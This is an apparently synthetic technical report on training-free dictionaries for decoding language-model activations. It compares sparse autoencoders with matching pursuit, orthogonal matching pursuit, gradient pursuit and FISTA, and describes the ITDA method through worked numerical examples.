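# Training-free dictionaries for neural network activations, decoded with matching pursuit

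## Activations, dictionaries and what training-free means

A training-free dictionary is a fixed set of vectors that researchers pick or compute, rather than learn, and use to try to rebuild a neural network's internal states. It is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. Since 2023 the usual tool in this field has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, shallow network that learns its dictionary by gradient descent. Training-free methods instead take their vectors from the network under study: recorded internal states, averages over labelled examples, or one computed vector per word in the vocabulary. A search procedure, usually matching pursuit or a related algorithm, then looks for the few vectors that best rebuild a given state.

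### One activation, many features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector after a given layer is an activation. Vision models have similar activations for each patch of an image. Collecting activations from a small model is quick. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one pass of about 40 seconds on a single GPU yields 210,000 of them from Pythia-70M, a research model whose residual stream is 512 numbers wide. With very large models, collecting activations itself takes a lot of compute.

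The single numbers in an activation rarely mean much, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the leading explanation, superposition, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". The activation x is then a weighted sum,

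x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i and fᵢ is its strength on this token, zero for most features most of the time. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for exponentially more if they may deviate slightly from perpendicular, a geometric fact that O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer in support of the idea. The price is interference: a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that happens to be active. As long as few features are active at once, the price stays low.

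Researchers have not settled how closely real networks follow this picture. Shi and colleagues point out that some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can represent. Every method in this field, trained or not, still assumes that activations are weighted sums of directions.

### The sparse coding problem

Taking the sum apart again is a problem much older than language models. Stack n candidate vectors, each of length one, as the rows of a matrix D. That matrix is the dictionary and its rows are the atoms. A code a is a list of n coefficients, one per atom, so that aD is the rebuilt activation. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, state the task in its standard form:

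minimise ‖x − aD‖ subject to ‖a‖₀ ≤ L0

The double bars around x − aD denote ordinary length, and ‖a‖₀ counts the nonzero coefficients. The number of atoms needed to reconstruct an activation exactly depends on the dictionary. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third atom alone reconstructs the activation exactly with a coefficient of 5, so L0 = 1. Without that atom, an exact reconstruction needs the other two, with coefficients 3 and 4.

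*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that finding the best code is NP-hard even when the dictionary is given. No known method is both exact and fast in every case, so all practical methods approximate the best code. With 4,096 atoms and an L0 of 20, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ sets of atoms to choose from.

One task is to choose D, which the formula takes as given, and the other is to find a for each new x. O'Neill and colleagues call the first dictionary learning and the second sparse inference. Keeping them separate clears up much of the confusion about what training contributes.

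### How a sparse autoencoder does both jobs

An SAE consists of an encoder, which produces the code f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from it:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. An SAE's atom together with its coefficient is called a latent. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and both offsets together, over many activations, to lower a loss of the form ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where S penalises codes that are not sparse and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on 500 million tokens each for the benchmark suite *SAEBench*.

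The variants differ mostly in the function σ and the penalty. In the original ReLU SAE, σ sets negative values to zero and S is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty removes some coefficients but also shrinks the rest, which makes reconstructions less accurate. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the k largest values for each activation. Given encoder outputs of 2.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.7, ReLU keeps the three positive values, while TopK with k = 2 keeps only 2.1 and 1.7. TopK fixes L0 in advance, and Nelson and colleagues call it currently the most popular choice. BatchTopK fixes only the average count over a batch, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Gated SAEs separate the decision to use a latent from the estimate of its size. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct on their own, so that general concepts are not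 absorbed into specialised ones.

During training, latents can stop firing and never recover. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents die in wide SAEs without countermeasures. The learned features also depend on the random starting point. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a comparison on Llama-3-8B in which two SAEs trained on the same data shared only 30% of their features.

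The encoder makes an SAE fast to use by replacing a fresh search on each activation with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, an arrangement known as amortised inference. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this reduces accuracy. The encoder begins with a linear map from an activation of M numbers into a code space of N dimensions, with N larger than M, so its outputs before the nonlinearity all lie in an M-dimensional slice of that space. No nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately can then recover every sparse code from these outputs, even when a proper search would recover all of them exactly.

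Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the loss on synthetic activations, for which they knew the true atoms and coefficients. They trained SAEs, froze the dictionaries and solved for the coefficients again, sample by sample. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.862 to 0.947. With 12,288 atoms, training had failed to find the true dictionary, and the correlation stayed at 0.023. A better search therefore helps only if the dictionary is good. This matters for training-free methods, which put all their decoding-time effort into the search and have to get a good dictionary by other means.

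There is also an argument for the crude encoder. As Shi and colleagues relay it, the later layers of a network cannot run an iterative solver on the residual stream, so a code that only such a solver can find may describe something the network cannot use. The argument's proponents did not test it, but it seems plausible enough to me that I would not read too much into a gain in reconstruction alone.

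### What the term excludes

In this report, a training-free method builds its dictionary by selection or averaging and runs a new search to find the code for each activation. Unlike an SAE, it has no learned encoder and does not use gradient descent on the dictionary.

Building a training-free dictionary can still involve running the network to collect activations, setting a threshold for which ones to keep, averaging over labelled classes, or computing Jacobians (tables of derivatives showing how later outputs respond to small changes in an activation). It can also use the reconstruction error. ITDA, the best-known method of this kind, adds an activation to the dictionary when the existing atoms reconstruct it badly, and Leask and colleagues themselves speak of "training" the dictionary. But the error is used only to choose which vectors to add, never to change their direction.

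Several closely related methods are not training-free, because they learn their dictionaries by gradient descent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes experiments that keep a trained SAE's decoder, discard the encoder and find codes with gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that needs less compute. A training-free method would use the same kind of search, and one dictionary works at any L0. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE. Choi and colleagues drop the encoder altogether and solve for each code separately throughout training, but they still update the atoms by gradient steps.

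K-SVD, a classical algorithm from 2006, is best treated as an intermediate case. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds codes for a set of activations, often by matching pursuit. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it collects the activations whose codes use it, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best accounts for the remainder (the leading singular vector). It then repeats both steps. K-SVD uses no encoder and no gradient descent, so on a literal reading it meets both criteria for being training-free. But it does fit the atoms to the data, and the resulting directions were not recorded from any prompt.

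In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) reworked K-SVD to run on many processors. They fitted 4,096 atoms to 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in about 8 minutes at an L0 of 20. They estimate that the plain version would take over 30 days. The resulting dictionaries were generally competitive with SAEs on *SAEBench*, except on automated interpretability. So building a dictionary quickly does not by itself require giving up fitting. Selecting stored activations as atoms still has the advantage that each atom can be traced to the prompt and token that produced it, which fitting does not allow.

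### Four measures of a dictionary

Later comparisons use four measures, all in current use; *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for example, uses all four. They can be interpreted only alongside L0 and dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, in the limit, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one atom each and still teach us nothing. This is a practical concern for dictionaries of stored activations, because storing every activation seen so far would give the same result on that data.

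The **fraction of variance unexplained** (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the data:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance between the activations and x̄ is 50, and the average squared reconstruction error is 10, the FVU is 0.2 and the reconstructions explain 80% of the variance. An FVU of 1 is no better than reconstructing every activation as x̄, and the FVU can be higher than 1.

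This measure can be misleading because, in many models, a few enormous values, known as massive activations, put nearly all the variance along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately will score very well, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and its own error is negligible, the FVU outside it is the reported FVU divided by 1 − w, which in this case is about 890 times the reported value. The same formula applies to training-free dictionaries, because it doesn't depend on how the dictionary was made.

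The **cross-entropy loss score** asks how much of the model's ability to predict text survives. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the network finish its computation, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions:

score = (H_rec − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H_rec the loss with reconstructions, and H_zero the loss with the activation set to zero. With losses of 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score is −7.6 / −8.0, or 0.95. An increase of 0.4 in the loss is a considerable handicap for a language model, even though the score is close to the perfect value of 1. The score also depends on the floor, which here is H_zero. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, and if that gave a loss of 7.0, the same reconstruction would score 0.90. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against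 comparing scores that use different floors.

The **automated interpretability score** tests whether a description predicts when an atom is active. In Karvonen and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages, in shuffled order, activate the latent. The passages are ten random ones, the two with the strongest activation, and two sampled with probability proportional to activation strength. The score is the judge's accuracy, so 12 correct answers out of 14 give 0.86. If the latent is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71, so the useful range starts there.

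Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this score five times on one SAE with different random seeds and concluded that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random starting values, or held close to them, scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions, and matching an SAE's score is not a very demanding test for a training-free dictionary.

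**Sparse probing** starts from a concept that people have already labelled, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography. The tester averages each latent's coefficient over the tokens of every example, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) on those k numbers. Suppose one latent averages 0.9 on French texts and 0.05 on the rest, the largest gap of any latent. With k = 1, the classifier uses only that latent, and if it sorts 940 of 1,000 held-out texts correctly, the score is 0.94. High accuracy at small k means that the dictionary has isolated the concept in a few atoms, but it doesn't show that the network uses those atoms. Small differences in score can be noise. At k = 1, Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference at 0.035 for the standard *SAEBench* version, which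 draws on five datasets, and at 0.004 for a newer version with 113.

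## How matching pursuit turns an activation into a sparse code

A training-free dictionary has no encoder, so each new activation requires its own search for a code. The usual search is greedy. It picks the atom that accounts for the largest share of the activation, subtracts that share, and repeats the process on the remainder. Versions of this search pick atoms in nearly the same way but set the coefficients differently, which matters when atoms overlap.

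### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced matching pursuit (MP) as a way to write a signal as a sum of waveforms from a redundant dictionary. Statisticians already had the same idea under the name projection pursuit regression, as Tropp notes in *Greed is Good* (2004), a theoretical study of greedy search. For an activation x, the search begins with every coefficient at zero and a remainder r equal to x:

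1. Compute the inner product of r with every atom (multiply the entries pairwise and add up).
2. Pick the atom whose inner product c is largest in absolute value.
3. Add c to that atom's coefficient, and subtract c times the atom from r.
4. Go back to step 1. Stop after a set number of steps, or once r is short enough.

With two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation x = (1, 2), the inner products are 1 for d₁ and 2.2 for d₂, so MP picks d₂ with a coefficient of 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × d₂ = (1.32, 1.76) leaves a remainder of (−0.32, 0.24). Its inner product with d₁ is −0.32, so MP picks d₁ with that coefficient. The remainder is now (0, 0.24), and the squared error is 0.0576.

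Step 3 subtracts d₂'s contribution before d₁ gets its coefficient, so the part the two atoms share is not counted twice. Using the first two inner products, 1 and 2.2, as the coefficients would be quicker, but it would count that part twice and give a reconstruction of (2.32, 1.76), with a squared error of 1.8.

Each step lowers the squared length of the remainder by exactly c². In the example, it falls from 5 to 0.16 (5 minus 2.2²) and then to 0.0576. MP may still never reach zero. A third step returns to d₂ and adds 0.192 to its coefficient, a fourth returns to d₁, and every further step multiplies the squared error by 0.36, the square of the cosine similarity between the atoms. The coefficients approach 2.5 and −0.5, the values that rebuild x exactly. Because steps can reuse atoms, the number of steps can exceed L0. The solver that Leask and colleagues describe for ITDA is plain MP with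 signed coefficients. It adds each repeated pick to the atom's existing coefficient, so 40 steps give an L0 of at most 40.

When two atoms have nearly equal inner products with an activation, a small change in the activation can change which one MP picks first. With the same two atoms, the activation (1, 0.49) has inner products of 1 and 0.992, so MP starts with d₁. For (1, 0.51) they are 1 and 1.008, so it starts with d₂. At an L0 of 1, these two almost identical activations get codes with no atom in common. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) describes matching pursuits as chaotic maps.

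### Orthogonal matching pursuit

*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) changed how MP sets its coefficients. After step 3, the remainder is perpendicular to the latest atom but may again overlap with earlier ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) removes that overlap at every step. Several groups developed the method independently, and the earliest reference Tropp found is from 1989.

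1. Compute the inner product of the remainder with every atom.
2. Add the atom with the largest absolute inner product to the chosen set.
3. Refit the coefficients of all chosen atoms together by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close to x as it can.
4. Subtract that sum from x to get the new remainder, and go back to step 1 until the chosen set has the desired size.

In the example, OMP also starts with d₂, with a coefficient of 2.2, and then picks d₁. The refit solves a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 1 and 0.8a₂ = 2, giving a₂ = 2.5 and a₁ = −0.5. The squared error is zero, whereas MP left an error of 0.0576 with the same two atoms.

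OMP never picks an atom twice, because the remainder has no component along any atom already chosen. For the same reason, it is less likely to pick a near-duplicate of a chosen atom. If a new atom has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a chosen one, its inner product with the remainder can be at most 44% of the remainder's length. This helps avoid redundancy, but it makes the second feature harder to find when the activation contains two similar ones.

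Leask and colleagues use OMP in their pseudocode for building the ITDA dictionary but describe the solver as MP, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them. Given the same atoms, OMP fits an activation at least as well as MP, so fewer activations should exceed the error threshold for being added to the dictionary.

### Nonnegative coefficients

The worked example ends with a coefficient of −0.5 on d₁. If d₁ stands for "mentions a dog", it is hard to say what minus half a mention would be. SAE codes avoid the problem because their coefficients are usually never negative, and a fair comparison with an SAE may call for the same restriction. Nonnegative OMP makes two changes:

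1. Compute the inner products as before, but pick the atom with the largest positive one. Stop if none is positive.
2. Refit all chosen coefficients by least squares, subject to none of them falling below zero.
3. Recompute the remainder and repeat until the chosen set has the desired size.

Here the search stops after d₂. The remainder (−0.32, 0.24) has an inner product of −0.32 with d₁ and zero with d₂, so no atom qualifies, and the squared error stays at 0.16. Running ordinary OMP and then deleting the negative coefficient would leave 2.5 × d₂ = (1.5, 2), which has a larger squared error of 0.25.

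ITDA allows negative coefficients. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, Leask and colleagues found that large negative values made up only 0.000743% of the total, and that small values of either sign were hard to interpret. Requiring nonnegative coefficients would therefore rarely remove a large one in that dictionary, but it would also remove the small negative ones, whose contribution to the reconstruction is unknown.

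### Gradient pursuit

The refit in OMP means solving a separate least-squares problem for every activation after every pick. Graphics processors handle large batches of identical matrix multiplications much better. Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies introduced in 2008, replaces the full refit with a single step in the right direction:

1. Compute the inner product of the remainder r with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the chosen set.
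2. Keep the inner products of the chosen atoms as a list g. Up to a constant factor, this list is the direction in which changing the coefficients lowers the squared error fastest.
3. Form the vector v = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, summing over the chosen atoms only.
4. Set the step size to λ = (r · v) / (v · v), the value that lowers the error most along this direction.
5. Add λg to the coefficients, subtract λv from r, and go back to step 1.

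Step 2 adds no computation, because the search already needs those inner products to pick the next atom. For nonnegative codes, the method considers only positive inner products when it picks an atom, and after step 5 it sets any negative coefficient to zero.

On the two-atom example, gradient pursuit gives the same numbers as MP. After each step the remainder is perpendicular to the atom that has just changed, so g has only one nonzero entry. The two methods differ if we extend the activation to (1, 2, 0.3), give d₁ and d₂ a third entry of zero, and add the atom (0, 0, 1). MP, gradient pursuit and OMP all pick d₂, then d₁, then the new atom. MP sets the new coefficient to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, for a squared error of 0.0576. Gradient pursuit also raises the coefficient of d₂ from 2.2 to 2.392 in that step, which lowers the error to 0.0207. OMP again reaches zero error. Gradient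 pursuit does not reduce the error more than MP at every step, because one gradient step over several overlapping atoms can reduce it less than a full correction to the best one.

### Adjusting every coefficient at once

Greedy methods build up a code atom by atom. The main alternative is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which replaces the limit on L0 with a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

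minimise ½‖x − aD‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each iteration moves all the coefficients a little in the direction that lowers the error, then shrinks each one towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any that would cross zero to zero. A momentum term speeds up convergence. LISTA turns these iterations into the layers of a small network and learns their weights, so it needs training.

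*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares FISTA, LISTA and MP as tools for interpretation. It argues from the algorithms' properties, without a head-to-head experiment, and considers MP as the encoder of an SAE trained with it. Its main criticism is that MP gets the coefficients of correlated atoms wrong. Suppose an activation is α₁ times one atom plus α₂ times another, and the atoms have cosine similarity ρ. If MP picks the first atom first, it gives that atom a coefficient of α₁ + ρα₂, which includes part of the second atom's contribution. The second atom then gets (1 − ρ²)α₂, which is too small in magnitude. In the paper's example, the true coefficients are 2.5 and −0.5 and ρ = 0.6, and MP returns 2.2 and −0.32.

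Barin-Pacela and colleagues also object that MP cannot drop an atom it picked by mistake, whereas FISTA can switch atoms on and off until it converges. FISTA's code is the solution to a stated optimisation problem, and that solution is unique under mild conditions, while MP's code depends on the order of its picks. They do credit MP with an order that reads naturally from the dominant feature to finer ones.

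These objections apply fully only to MP that never revises a coefficient. Classical MP revises an atom's coefficient whenever it selects that atom again, and OMP revises all of them at every step. OMP never removes a wrong atom, but refitting can shrink its coefficient to zero if OMP later adds the right ones. FISTA's penalty also biases its coefficients. On the worked example with λ = 0.1, it converges to coefficients of 2.25 and −0.25, with a squared error of 0.05. With λ = 0.2, it drops d₁ entirely and gives d₂ a coefficient of 2.0, smaller than any of the greedy methods gives it. Choi and colleagues correct for this bias in their method by keeping the atoms FISTA selects and refitting the coefficients without the penalty. The case for FISTA over OMP therefore depends on whether it selects better atoms, which the comparison doesn't measure.

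### When OMP finds the right atoms

A low error shows that the chosen atoms fit the activation. Whether they are the atoms that actually went into it is a separate matter, and Tropp proved a condition under which OMP gets both right. Suppose x is exactly a weighted sum of k atoms. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. If

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

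then no other code is as short, and OMP recovers the k atoms and their coefficients exactly.

The condition above comes from bounding the inner products at the first pick. Let A be the largest absolute value among the true coefficients. The atom with that coefficient has an inner product with x of at least A(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most Aμ. An atom outside the true code has an inner product of at most Akμ. The first pick is certain to be an atom from the true code if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to the condition. After each refit the remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument also applies to the next pick.

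With a coherence of 0.1, the guarantee covers codes of up to five atoms. Geometry limits how low the coherence can go when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. For n atoms in d dimensions, Tropp gives the bound

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.031, so even with perfectly spread atoms the guarantee covers codes of at most 16 atoms. If any two atoms have a cosine similarity of a third or more, it covers only single-atom codes.

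Real activations easily exceed that mark. Those from one layer often share a large common component, such as the massive activations that can dominate the variance. If a shared component accounts for half of each activation's squared length and the remaining components are mutually perpendicular, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing exact duplicates from the dictionary does not help. ITDA's rule of adding only badly reconstructed activations does not necessarily keep similar ones out either. If a new activation has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a stored one, that atom leaves 19% of the new activation's squared length unexplained, which may be enough to exceed the threshold for adding it.

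One of Leask and colleagues' examples suggests that such overlaps occur. They decomposed a layer 40 activation of Llama 3.1 70B, taken from a patent text about a camera system, at an L0 of 40. At least four of the atoms in the code come from another patent, about a conductive part inside an insulator, and apparently from nearby tokens of the same passage. Their coefficients range from 0.78 to 2.76. These atoms more likely share the general style of a patent, with each also contributing something else, than represent four separate features of the camera text. The example does not include the cosine similarities needed to settle this.

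Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" because one pair of similar atoms determines it for the whole dictionary. His sharper measure, cumulative coherence, adds up the similarities between one atom and several others. It helps when most overlaps are tiny, but it still gives no guarantee for two-atom codes once any pair's similarity reaches 0.5. A more exact condition depends on the particular atoms in the true code. OMP succeeds if, when any other atom is approximated from these by least squares, the absolute values of the coefficients always add up to less than 1. Two atoms outside the code can then be near-duplicates without preventing recovery. But checking this condition on a real activation requires already knowing the true code.

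Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) can miss the true features when the dictionary contains stored activations, because each stored activation is itself a mixture of features. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "French" and (0, 1) for "legal text", and the dictionary contains both, along with a stored activation from a French contract, (0.6, 0.8). A new activation with equal amounts of both features is (1, 1). Its inner product with each pure atom is 1, but with the contract atom it is 1.4. OMP therefore picks the contract first, then "French", and refits to coefficients of 1.25 and 0.25. The squared error is zero and L0 is 2, the same as for the true code, but the result omits "legal text" and gives "French" a coefficient of 0.25 instead of 1. This example is extreme because any two non-parallel atoms fit perfectly in two dimensions, but in any dictionary with many overlapping atoms, different sets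 of atoms can fit an activation about equally well.

Tropp's bound for activations that are not exactly sparse is weaker still. If the cumulative coherence over k atoms is at most a third, OMP's error is at most √(1 + 6k) times the lowest error possible with k atoms. At k = 20, OMP's error could be up to 11 times the lowest possible. Dictionaries with strongly overlapping atoms don't meet the coherence condition, so the bound does not apply to them.

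All these are worst-case results, and OMP often does much better. In *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Tropp and Gilbert (2007) show that with random measurements, the number of dimensions OMP needs grows in proportion to k ln n, where earlier results required k². For k = 60 active atoms out of n = 3,072, ignoring constants, that is about 480 dimensions instead of 3,600. A 768-dimensional residual stream would be large enough under the k ln n result but far too small under the k² results. The improvement depends on randomness, which spreads the atoms' directions evenly. Synthetic benchmarks usually draw their atoms at random and so meet this condition, but activations from a language model are not guaranteed to be spread evenly.

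### What a better search gains on a fixed dictionary

Replacing an SAE's encoder with a search algorithm should show whether the choice of search matters in practice. O'Neill and colleagues use the term "amortisation gap" for the difference between the best code the encoder can predict and the best code an unconstrained search could find. They credit Google DeepMind's interpretability team with the idea of measuring this gap on trained SAEs. In 2024, that team kept the decoders of its SAEs and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, which it called inference-time optimisation.

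On a one-layer language model, replacing the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit preserved clearly more of the model's predictive performance at the same L0. Part of the gain came from choosing different latents, since gradient pursuit also beat a control that kept the encoder's strongest latents and only refitted their coefficients. A latent's strong activations mostly occurred in the same places under both methods, but its weak activations overlapped very little. A quick manual inspection, not a systematic study, showed no obvious difference in interpretability. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99 and remained the best even when the search used far fewer atoms. A random dictionary of the same size performed very badly with the same search.

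O'Neill and colleagues then separated the two factors on synthetic data with 16 true features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. Given the true dictionary, a search that started from the encoder's code scored best. When the SAE had to learn the dictionary itself, the same search did about as well as the encoder. Full sparse coding, which also used a search while learning its dictionary, scored over 10% higher. The search took gradient steps on a penalised objective, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that matching pursuit might have done better.

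O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether codes from an iterative search are harder to interpret. On layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, they trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms, one with a standard SAE encoder, one with a larger neural network as the encoder, and one with an iterative search of 100 steps per batch. A language model described 500 atoms from each and then predicted where they were active. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.6 for both the SAE and the search, and 0.83 for the larger encoder. By this measure, the search's atoms were about as interpretable as the SAE's, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect the search was poorly tuned. All three dictionaries were trained, so the result is only weak evidence about dictionaries of stored activations.

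The synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues cover two types of SAE at four dictionary sizes. For each setting, they generated a million 768-dimensional activations, each with about 60 random active atoms, and used FISTA to re-optimise the codes. In the table, "dictionary match" is the average cosine similarity between paired learned and true atoms. The arrows point from the encoder's result to the search's result.

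| SAE type | Atoms | Dictionary match | Correlation with true coefficients | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.659 → 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.633 → 0.872 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 → 0.672 | 0.434 → 0.585 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.268 → 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 | 0.812 → 0.920 |
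| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 | 0.646 → 0.699 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.403 → 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.400 → 0.423 |

The full results support the earlier point that a better search needs a good dictionary. The clearest example is the two largest TopK dictionaries, where the search explains about 2 percentage points more of the variance but brings the coefficients no closer to their true values. Someone who measured only reconstruction would have counted this as an improvement.

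Barin-Pacela and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments that test new combinations of familiar features. FISTA recovered the coefficients almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. With dictionaries from SAEs, it mostly scored about the same as the SAEs' own encoders, with correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, and varying the penalty over three orders of magnitude made little difference. In a wider set of tests, replacing the SAEs' encoders with FISTA closed part of the gap. A version that alternated FISTA with updates to the dictionary reached about 0.75 to 0.95 on smaller problems but fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, because it also failed to learn the dictionary.

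The difference between this result and the large gains in the upper rows of the table is probably due mostly to the quality of the dictionaries. Choi and colleagues' small SAEs had found nearly all the true directions, but most of the SAEs in the other study had not. On a problem with 5,000 features, the TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct. Refitting their coefficients by least squares made the results worse.

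The true features of real activations are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the codes by training classifiers on the complete codes for sparse-probing datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, their alternating method averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. This shows that a search at this scale is practical. However, the alternating method also learned its own dictionary, so the search alone may not explain the whole gain over the SAE.

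None of these experiments used stored activations as atoms, but the synthetic set-ups allow a rough estimate of how well such atoms would match individual features. An activation that is the sum of 60 perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine similarity of 1/√60, or about 0.13, with each feature. That is lower than the dictionary match of 0.181 in the worst row of the table. By this measure, a dictionary of raw activations would match individual features poorly, and no search method could fix that. It might still reconstruct new activations well, since they are also mixtures of features.

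## Choosing stored activations as the dictionary

The idea of describing one activation in terms of others comes from work on comparing networks, which did not involve reconstructing activations. ITDA replaces the list of similarities used there with a sparse code and adds a rule for choosing which activations to keep.

### Relative representations

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights will produce different activations for the same input. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues noticed that the angles between activations nevertheless stay about the same (*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, 2022). For example, if one network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0.8, 0.6), and a second network's activations are rotated by a quarter turn, the second network represents "cat" as (0, 1) and "dog" as (−0.6, 0.8). The coordinates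 all differ, but the cosine similarity between the two words is 0.8 in both networks.

Their method fixes a set of inputs, called anchors, and describes any other input x by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ))

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space leaves this list of similarities unchanged, but shifting the space changes it, so the method relies on activations being roughly centred on zero. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the method, points out that cosine similarity can only compare vectors from the same space. The method gets around this by comparing each network's activation for an input with that network's own activations for a shared set of anchor inputs. Only the lists of similarities pass from one network to the other.

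Moschella and colleagues tried this on about 20,000 English words in FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors with different training data. They used 300 randomly chosen words as anchors. The average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in the two sets was 0.01 for the raw vectors and 0.86 for the relative representations. With relative representations, a word's nearest neighbour in the other set was usually the same word.

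A relative representation has an entry for every anchor and is not designed to reconstruct x, so it is not a sparse code. With (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) as anchors, the activation (1, 2) from the earlier matching pursuit example has the relative representation (0.45, 0.98). These are the inner products from the first step of matching pursuit, divided by the length of x. Such numbers work for comparing inputs but, as that example showed, not as coefficients for a reconstruction.

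### The ITDA algorithm

Leask and colleagues kept the anchors, now as atoms, and used matching pursuit to find a few that add up to the activation. They also wanted a repeatable way of choosing the atoms, so that dictionaries from different models could be compared. Their construction goes through a stream of activations once:

1. Start with some initial atoms. The text of the paper uses the most frequent activations, while the pseudocode also allows a random sample or an empty dictionary.
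2. Take the next activation x and find its sparse code a with the current dictionary D, using at most L0 atoms.
3. Compute the squared error ‖x − aD‖². If it exceeds a threshold τ, add x to the dictionary.
4. Scale the new atom to length one.
5. Remove repeated atoms.
6. If the application needs a fixed number of atoms, crop the dictionary to that size.

Some activations can be "most frequent" because activations can repeat exactly, even though two long vectors of decimals would almost never match by chance. In a language model that reads from left to right, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so prompts that open with the same words have identical activations over those words. In the Llama 3.1 70B dictionary, one atom has a coefficient of exactly 4.331 on three prompts that open with "Q:How".

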